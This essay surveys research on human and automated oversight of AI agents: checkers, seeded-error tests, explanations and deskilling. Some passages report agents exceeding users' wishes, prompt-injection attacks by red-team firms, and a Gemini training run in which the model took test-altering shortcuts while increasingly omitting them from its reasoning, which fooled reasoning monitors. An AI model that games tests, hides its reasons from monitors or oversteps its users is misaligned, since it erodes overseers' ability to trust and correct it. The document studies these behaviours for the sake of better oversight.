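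Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of its checker. The checker saw the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage answered yes or no and leaned towards blocking. A slower second stage reasoned about whatever the first stage flagged. When the checker blocked an action, the agent received the reason and looked for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent had to stop and a person took over the decision.

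A checker could also improve human review by filtering what people see. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A checker that catches 89% of the dangerous actions would flag 89 of them. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the earlier version on its employees' ordinary work. At that rate, the checker would also flag about 40 safe actions. A person who reviews only the flagged actions would have 129 cases instead of 10,000, and more than two-thirds of them would be dangerous. The prevalence effect would then matter much less. But nobody would see the 11 dangerous actions that the checker missed.

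There are good reasons to be cautious about the evidence. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. The study also tested clearly dangerous commands in a coding environment, rather than less clear-cut cases such as doubtful insurance claims. It compared the checker with people as they usually behave, so it doesn't show that a checker beats a careful expert with enough time. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

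Its evidence from real use is weaker than its experimental evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic also commissioned outside firms to attack the system. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the checker works, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against these models without it. A test by Apollo Research is more informative. The checker missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened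 it.

The checker's performance depends heavily on the type of danger. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the earlier version missed 17%. Usually it had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an early version, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, particularly because file edits could bypass the checker.

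A more basic objection is that an AI now enforces part of the control boundary. If the checker and the agent come from the same company, they may misinterpret a request in the same way. The supplier also writes most of the checker's rules, although customers can add their own, so a firm that switches the checker on without reading the rules lets the supplier set part of its boundary. The retailer could sensibly use a checker in place of a clerk who approves small refunds in nine seconds, but not in place of the $250 cap in the gateway, which applies however persuasive a customer's message is.

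### Testing the reviewers at the refund desk

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that clerks have had training and that a stop button exists, while an experiment can show whether the clerks find errors and press the button in time. Checklists are much cheaper, but a team of clerks could pass one while catching only 13.6% of errors.

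The most direct experiment is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Suppose the American branch's clerks review 2,000 claims a week. Each week, the head of operations adds 20 invented claims with wrong recommendations, such as a refund for a kettle that the customer has already returned, or a refusal that overlooks a letter from a repair shop. The payment system has to recognise and hold these claims so that a missed error costs nothing. After five weeks, the branch has 100 results.

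If the clerks caught 80 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If they caught all 100, they could still be missing about 3% of such errors, because a team with a 3% miss rate would catch 100 in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With only 20 seeded errors, they could catch every one and still be missing about 14% of such errors.

Those margins apply only to errors like the seeded ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a manager's choice of errors could largely determine the result. The branch should take its examples from the agent's real mistakes, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and together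 they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Adding 20 errors to a stream that already contains about 20 doubles how often clerks meet one, which may make them more alert. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people classify images of blood cells and told them the right answer for about a third of the images. When cancerous cells made up half of the images with answers instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A firm can use this effect to keep its reviewers alert, but it should expect them to overturn more correct decisions, and it can't assume that the catch rate will last once the seeding stops.

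Review time is easier to collect, and is useful when compared with difficulty. If clerks spend as long on a $900 laptop with conflicting evidence as on a phone case, they are probably not reading the laptop file. Participants in the hidden-defect experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

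### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the AI, but this rate doesn't show what share of the AI's errors they catch. If reviewers override 1% of an agent's proposals, they may be catching every error of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, or only a fifth of the errors of an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. Even a good automated reviewer approves nearly everything. OpenAI reports that its own approves around 99% of the actions it examines.

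A trend in the rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 28% to 42% between the first and last tenth of their reviews, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined over the same months.

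Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code needs fewer comments, and all four main agents received updates during the period, so the code may have improved. Without a measure of code quality, the data can't show which explanation is right. Seeding errors into the code would settle the question, because the tester would know which approvals were wrong.

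An override rate is easier to interpret when a second person independently decides some of the same cases. For a sample of claims, a second clerk decides without seeing either the agent's recommendation or the first clerk's decision. If the first clerks agree with the agent in 99% of these cases and the second clerks in only 85%, the recommendation is probably influencing the first clerks a great deal. The comparison doesn't show who is right, so somebody has to examine the disagreements. It also works for choices without a right answer, such as how generous to be to a loyal customer, where seeded errors make no sense.

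Extra reviewers can also catch more errors in daily work, but this depends on how many of them must object to stop a decision. Suppose each of three clerks independently catches 49% of errors, roughly the rate of the students who looked for rare cancerous cells. If a majority must object, the group catches 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or about 48.5%, slightly less than one clerk alone. In Epping and colleagues' data, majority votes likewise missed more of the rare cells than the average individual did. If any one clerk can stop a payment, the group catches 1 − 0.51³, or 87%. But if each clerk wrongly objects to 2% of good payments, the three together would stop almost 6% of them. Real clerks also tend to miss the same errors, which makes the gain smaller.

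The branch should also rehearse stopping the agent. In a drill, the head of operations might load a misread returns policy into a test copy of the system and time how long the staff take to notice and pause the agent. If the real agent handles 10,000 requests in a 40-hour week, it would process another 125 for every half-hour of delay. Staff should also practise the hand-back procedure during the drill.

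### Surveillance and gaming

This measurement is also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and tracking review times and override rates, but they warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people are rewarded for meeting it.

Clerks could game all of these tests. If their pay depends on catching seeded errors, they can reject anything slightly odd, and honest customers will wait longer for their money. If it depends on review time, they can leave a file open without reading it. Tracking keystrokes would be worse, because it could penalise careful clerks. In the experiment with hidden defects, participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading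 or thinking during that time.

Individual scores are also too unreliable to use as a basis for reward or punishment. If five clerks share the 100 seeded errors, each gets 20. A clerk whose true catch rate is 80% could easily catch from 13 to 19 of them, so two equally good clerks may score 65% and 95%. The branch can avoid much of the surveillance by reporting results for the whole desk. It should tell clerks about the tests but not which claims are invented, and count wrongly overturned decisions as well as missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

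Managers also have reasons to rig the tests. A head of operations who wants to keep the review step can seed obvious errors and report a 95% catch rate, while one who wants to abolish it can seed errors nobody could find. Someone outside the refund desk should therefore choose the errors, and the branch should decide before the test what catch rate would lead it to change the process.

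## The information people need to understand an AI's decision

A clerk who misses a seeded error may not have been careless. If the agent's summary left out the letter from the repair shop, she had little chance of spotting the wrongful refusal, and more training wouldn't have helped. To interpret a low catch rate, the branch needs to know what information its reviewers had.

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call a person's understanding of what is going on "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: noticing the facts, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what comes next. A person can reach one level without reaching the next. For example, a clerk might notice a customer's third claim in a month without realising that all three concern the same faulty model of kettle.

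| | Noticing the facts | Grasping what they mean | Foreseeing what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund | A $900 laptop has a broken hinge, and a repair shop blames a manufacturing fault | The returns policy probably covers the fault, although the agent proposes a refusal | The refusal goes out at 17:00, and the customer may dispute the card payment |
| The week's pattern | Refusals rose from 20 to 50 of the 200 laptop claims | The rise began with a software update, so customers probably haven't changed | The agent will wrongly refuse about 30 customers a week until someone intervenes |
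| The whole system | The agent uses a fraud score from another tool | Refusals raise a customer's next score, which leads to more refusals | Some honest customers will find it harder and harder to get a refund |

A clerk needs only the top row to settle the laptop claim. The branch's refund manager also needs weekly totals, because even a careful reader of single claims won't discover that refusals have more than doubled. Whoever decides which tools to connect needs to know about the fraud score.

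Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose situation awareness when they stop doing a task and only receive information about it. They still have to be alert enough to step in at the right moment, which gets harder the less often an agent needs their help.

### A usable record of one decision

A good decision record lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and why. For the laptop claim, it might look like this:

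| Part of the record | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Message, order and three photographs. The agent did not open the repair shop's letter | Case system |
| Options considered | Refund or refuse. The agent did not consider a repair | Agent |
| Choice | Refuse | Case system |
| Reasons | "No evidence of a manufacturing fault" | Agent |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and the returns policy in force that day | Case system |
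| What the reviewer saw | A two-line summary and one photograph, for nine seconds | Case system |
| Whether anyone could still intervene | Yes. The clerk approved at 14:10, and the refusal went out at 17:00 | Case system |

This record quickly shows how the mistake happened. The agent never opened the letter, and the clerk's screen didn't show that there was one. Without the entry on what she saw, an investigator who found the letter in the file might conclude that she had ignored it. The last entry matters because most logs would show an approval at 17:05 the same way as an earlier one, even though by then the clerk could no longer have stopped anything. A customer may also have a legal right to an explanation, and the branch would struggle to give an accurate one without such a record.

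The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that AI systems give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale for each output. A score of 90% is useful only if the system is right about 90% of the time when it gives that score, and the organisation would have to check this against past cases. The rationale is harder to check, because only the system can supply its reasons.

### Why a full log isn't enough

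If the agent takes 15 steps per request, 10,000 requests a week produce 150,000 log entries. Reading them at five seconds each would take 208 hours, or about a full working week for five people. They would know what the agent did, but often not why. Mitchell and colleagues describe the traces that agents leave as dense, long and scattered across components. Even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer from these traces.

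People can also miss what a fact means when they read a short document. The professionals in Iqbal's study took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent and also evaluated a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded people who hadn't adopted the software under study, an exclusion the text stated openly. The analysis also reported correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, next to a passage on what a negative correlation would mean, but nobody pointed out that there was essentially no correlation.

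### When explanations improve judgment

An explanation can help a clerk recognise when the agent is wrong, or it can just make her follow the agent more often. If the agent is usually right, either effect will raise her accuracy. Researchers therefore have to count separately how often people follow good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy,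 but mainly by making people follow the AI more in general, which helps when it is right three times out of four.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow both correct and incorrect predictions more often, but didn't measurably improve accuracy. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite similarly found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the prediction didn't improve it further.

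One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't evaluate its content, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues. A fluent paragraph about the laptop may reassure a clerk even if it never mentions the hinge.

Explanations can work much better than this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answer was right for six of the ten.

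| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanation as well as its answer did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They scored 24 points higher than people who saw only the answer. About two-thirds of that gain came from following the AI more often when it was right, and the rest came from correcting it more often when it was wrong. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

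In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations did not improve people's accuracy on visual puzzles. The 27 participants chose an answer by themselves, reconsidered after seeing the AI's answer, and reconsidered again after an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

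A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of the question, while an account of a visual pattern is harder to verify. This fits other research that Mishra and colleagues cite, in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they got an explanation. But the two experiments also used different AI models, and each LSAT group had only 20 people, so the type of task may not be the whole reason.

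At the refund desk, "the courier recorded no damage" is a useful explanation because the clerk can check it in the courier's report. If the explanation is "the crack doesn't look like transit damage", she mostly has to take the agent's word for it. According to research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), sources help people reject wrong answers from a language model, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people open them. The branch could display the relevant line of the courier's report beside the agent's claim instead of linking to it.

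### An agent's account of its own reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Training can make this reasoning less informative, which limits its use as a source for the "reasons" entry in a decision record. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for instance by altering the tests that a program has to pass. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

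Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, but anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages don't show how often released models leave out their real reasons.

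The branch can test some of the reasons its agent gives. If the agent cites a letter it never opened, staff can find the contradiction in the case system's log. For other reasons, they can remove the cited fact from a test copy of the claim and run the agent several times. Suppose the agent says it refused a claim because the photographs were blurred. If it refuses just as often with sharp photographs, the blur probably didn't decide the matter, though the file may contain another reason that was enough by itself for a refusal.

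### Doing the work through an agent

People might be expected to understand a decision better if they helped to produce it. In Iqbal's study, designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists thought aloud while working with a coding agent for half an hour. They had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, using data that, as the instructions pointed out, didn't record who had left.

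Without guidance, the agent filled the gap in a way that made the result meaningless. It might, for example, label everyone who attended few meetings as a leaver, and then use meeting attendance to "predict" who would leave. Such a model can score above 90% without revealing anything about real departures. Data scientists call this label leakage. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had this flaw in their work and did not notice it.

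The participants who delegated more finished more as a result, but they understood less of what they had produced. The researchers could score the understanding of eighteen participants. The seven who understood the most completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Two designers handed in complete work but couldn't explain how their models worked, and hadn't realised that the data lacked a record of who had left.

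The link between delegation and invalid solutions is less certain. The high-understanding group's work scored 62% for validity and the others' work scored 51%. In a study this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. All the participants also came from one company and did one task under time pressure.

Expertise helped people understand only when they used it. Experts scored 51% on average and novices scored 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the work to three sub-agents, didn't look at the intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

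Asking people how closely they supervise an agent may not reveal how closely they actually do. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the task than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. Some of the gap may have arisen because the task was unfamiliar, while their answers were about their normal work.

### Changing how the clerk receives advice

To counter anchoring, the branch could hide the agent's proposal until the clerk has recorded her own decision, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The record will then also show how often she changed her mind after seeing the proposal. This gives only partial protection, because in the farming cooperative trial most analysts who had already taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed.

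Committing to an answer could also make people hold on to their mistakes. In the experiment with visual puzzles, where everyone answered before seeing the AI's choice, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their own accuracy reached only 50% after they saw its answers. Since everyone answered first, we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have done better without doing so. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that making people think before they accept advice reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. At the refund desk, that effort makes more sense for a disputed refund on a laptop than for one on a phone case.

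Another option is to show the clerk the best case for a refund and the best case for a refusal, without recommending either. This follows an argument, which Mishra and colleagues also cite, that explanations work better as evidence to weigh than as support for a conclusion the system has already reached. But in their own experiment, seeing the AI's two assessments disagree didn't change what people decided, which is some reason to doubt this approach. They suggest explaining the conflict itself. For the laptop, the screen could state that the repair shop blames the hinge, that a photograph shows a dent beside it, and that an inspection might reveal which came first. Presenting both sides is also risky because a language model can write a plausible case for a hopeless option and make a clear-cut claim look finely balanced.

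A person can review the work in logical units, rather than as a single verdict or a list of 15 technical steps. The clerk would decide in turn whether the laptop was faulty on arrival, whether the policy covers the fault and which remedy to offer. In Iqbal's study, participants who explored the data and divided up the task scored 65% for validity but finished only 18% of the task. Those who pasted the whole assignment into the agent scored 51% and finished 82%. Four of the five people in the first group were experts, so their skill may explain the better validity scores. One software engineer with less data-science experience said that when the agent produced a lot of code at once, it was hard to understand, let alone correct, which is a plausible reason for working in steps.

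Somebody also has to compare the agent's summaries with the original files, because reading the agent's output closely is not enough. One designer in the study kept reading the output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Two other participants had agents check their own or each other's work, and neither participant found the label leakage.

The branch could make this comparison part of its Monday check of 20 decisions. If 5% of summaries leave out something important, and the checker always recognises an omission, checking 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one. Over four weeks, the chance rises to 98%. The checker should read the file before the summary, so that the summary doesn't bias their reading of the file.

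Clerks may dislike some of these changes. *Is That Clear?* cites studies in which prompting users to deliberate reduced over-reliance but led to worse user ratings. In Iqbal's study, people who trusted the agent more were also more satisfied and more confident in their results, although their work was no better. But the AI explanations that worked best on the LSAT questions also received the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust.

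Asking clerks which of two screens they prefer could therefore lead the branch to pick the one that lets more errors through. The branch would learn more by testing both screens on cases with planted errors, then counting how many errors clerks miss and how many correct decisions they overturn with each. Clerks' complaints still matter, because those who find a step pointless may start typing "agree" into the box without opening the file.

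## How skill and working knowledge are lost and kept

The American branch's clerks can judge the agent's refunds because they used to decide refunds themselves. As the agent takes over more claims, the clerks get less of the practice that taught them how. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the system and takes over when it fails. Operators who only watch lose physical skills through lack of practice. Their knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Yet when they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need to take unusual actions and use more skill than normal operation requires.

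Courses can't easily replace the lost practice. Bainbridge argues that working knowledge of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". The first people to supervise an automated plant could rely on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors lack. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

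An organisation can lose its reviewers' skill without being careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to keep its reviewers in practice while an automated checker does much of the work. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled reviewer catches while it is running, so the organisation saves money by paying for less practice. In the paper's numerical example, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first breaks down. With the worst checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%.

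These numbers follow from assumptions and don't describe real firms. In the model, the better checker still has the lower expected cost, so an organisation that only minimises cost will accept the weak reserve. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of errors during any breakdown would raise its costs by about 15%.

### Tired approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "Oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss tiredness and loss of skill together, but a firm has to deal with them differently. A tired clerk recovers after a break, but a clerk who has read only summaries for a year may be unable to judge a disputed laptop claim even when rested. Some of their evidence shows neither problem directly. For example, they cite a finding that people had reduced brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model,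 but researchers measured this during use, so it doesn't show a lasting loss.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards plans for reading smoothly. Agents then write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers check them even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and the evidence for it is uneven.

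| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check less closely after many approvals | Fairly good. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people who met the command late in a session blocked it less often |
| Long use of AI weakens the skill that reviewers need | Mixed, as studies of doctors and programmers show |
| Developers treat careless approvals as signs of success | Plausible. Training on human feedback is common, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that developers train on careless approvals of agents' actions |
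| Agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Conjecture. Related research found that people prefer and trust models that flatter them |
| Such work weakens reviewers' judgment further | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues think training on approvals can be part of oversight only if developers audit those approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. A developer could, for example, discard the approvals from any session in which the reviewer missed an error planted as a test.

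### Colonoscopies without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen, and compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards.

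The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But patients and doctors were not randomly assigned, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

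| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After adjustment for differences among patients and among doctors, their results before and after using it were about the same. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout, perhaps because they had never relied on the AI much. The trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

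The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If they are right, the risk at a refund desk is greatest in the first days after its AI agent fails, when the clerks, like the Polish doctors, have recently been working with AI.

### Programmers learning a new library

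The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a beginner never becomes good. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks that used Trio, a software library new to all of them. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

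Programmers who had worked with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when checking an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think probably helped them learn.

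How people used the assistant seems to matter. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those seven may have been better learners anyway. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so experienced people can also fail to acquire a new skill. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure how much either group would have known a month later.

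Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. It was concentrated among people who asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

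In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary chatbot raised results on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam results by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127% and did not detectably lower exam results. This is stronger evidence that the chatbot's design matters, because the researchers decided which students got hints.

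A firm can detect deskilling by testing its experts without AI and comparing the results with earlier ones. A junior who has always worked with AI has no earlier results to compare, and their assisted work may look fine for years. Closing the gap is probably harder too, since the firm has to teach the skill from the beginning instead of refreshing it.

### What only the refund desk knows

Some working knowledge belongs to a team more than to any one person. Suppose the branch waits 24 hours before refunding any order paid for with a gift card. The rule dates from a fraud in which thieves bought gift cards with stolen bank cards, but nobody wrote that down. The clerks also know that one courier's depot doesn't record damage at weekends, so "no damage recorded" isn't evidence that a Saturday delivery arrived intact. And they know how to run the desk by hand, including whom to phone at the courier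 and what to do when a customer's card has expired.

Experienced clerks pass on much of this knowledge when a newcomer makes a mistake or asks why. If the branch stops hiring newcomers, that teaching stops, and the knowledge is lost when the last experienced clerk leaves. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire tacit skill, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words.

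The branch can also lose this knowledge while keeping all its clerks. Suppose it asks the agent to redesign the claims process. The agent merges eleven steps into three and drops the 24-hour wait, because the wait delays customers and there has been no gift-card fraud for two years. The wait may be the reason there was no fraud. A clerk who remembers the thieves could object, but only if someone shows her the change. Soon the manual is out of date, and nobody has ever run the new process by hand.

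Writing the reason next to the rule would probably have prevented the wait. Notes are less useful for running the desk in an emergency. Bainbridge points out that written procedures can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill in the gaps.

### Fewer beginners to become experts

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll data to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it rose by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

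Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines came in occupations that rely heavily on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that depend more on practice and mentoring. If AI is the reason, firms want experienced workers but are hiring fewer of the young people who would gain that experience.

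Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Canadian data give further grounds for doubt. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study that found "no broad evidence" of substantial decreases in hiring because of AI. The study compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, we would expect a larger fall in the exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists,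 mentions tariffs and changes in immigration among other possible causes. The Canadian age group is much wider, so it could hide a problem among graduates in their early twenties.

The supply of experts depends more on the number of beginners than on why that number falls. A branch that stops hiring juniors because of tariffs will also be short of senior clerks later. Gan and Gan's model shows how far ahead a firm has to plan. Suppose the branch needs ten people who can settle laptop claims unaided, loses 10% of them a year, and has to train newcomers for four years before they can do the same. To have ten left after three years, just before the newcomers are ready, it needs almost 14 now (10 / 0.9³ ≈ 13.7).

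### Which skills need to survive

One objection is that people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial offers some support for the view that people adapt, but it shows at most that doctors can work well again once the AI is gone, not that they can learn to supervise an AI that is still in use and changes with every update.

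A better objection is that many skills aren't worth keeping. Bainbridge accepts that a process should shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. If the agent fails, claims for $15 phone cases can wait until it works again, so the branch doesn't need a reserve of people who can process them quickly. Gan and Gan also note that a firm can preserve the ability to check work without keeping every task that taught it, as long as simulations or exercises teach the same thing.

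Human skill may not help much even in important cases. Bainbridge argues that if a firm uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, a person who has to decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task". A second AI system from another supplier may then be a better backup than a clerk, unless both systems make the same mistake. The branch has the strongest reason to maintain skills for claims that can't wait and that people can judge well. It also needs people who understand the work well enough to decide what the agent's goals should be.

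AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures for those who had trained with AI, though six doctors are too few to settle the matter. In a much larger trial that Fan describes, 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. The participants did the task themselves and the AI commented. A firm can arrange this during training, but it is harder at work, where a clerk with a long queue has good reason to ask the AI for the answer.

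### Practice and its price

Aviation shows that practice can help maintain skill but is easily neglected. According to Gan and Gan, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors in 2013 and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Yet in 2016 a government inspector found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, which made it hard to tell whether its advice was being followed.

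Firm minimums are easier to enforce. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a test every year, which matters because working enough hours doesn't show that someone is still good at the job.

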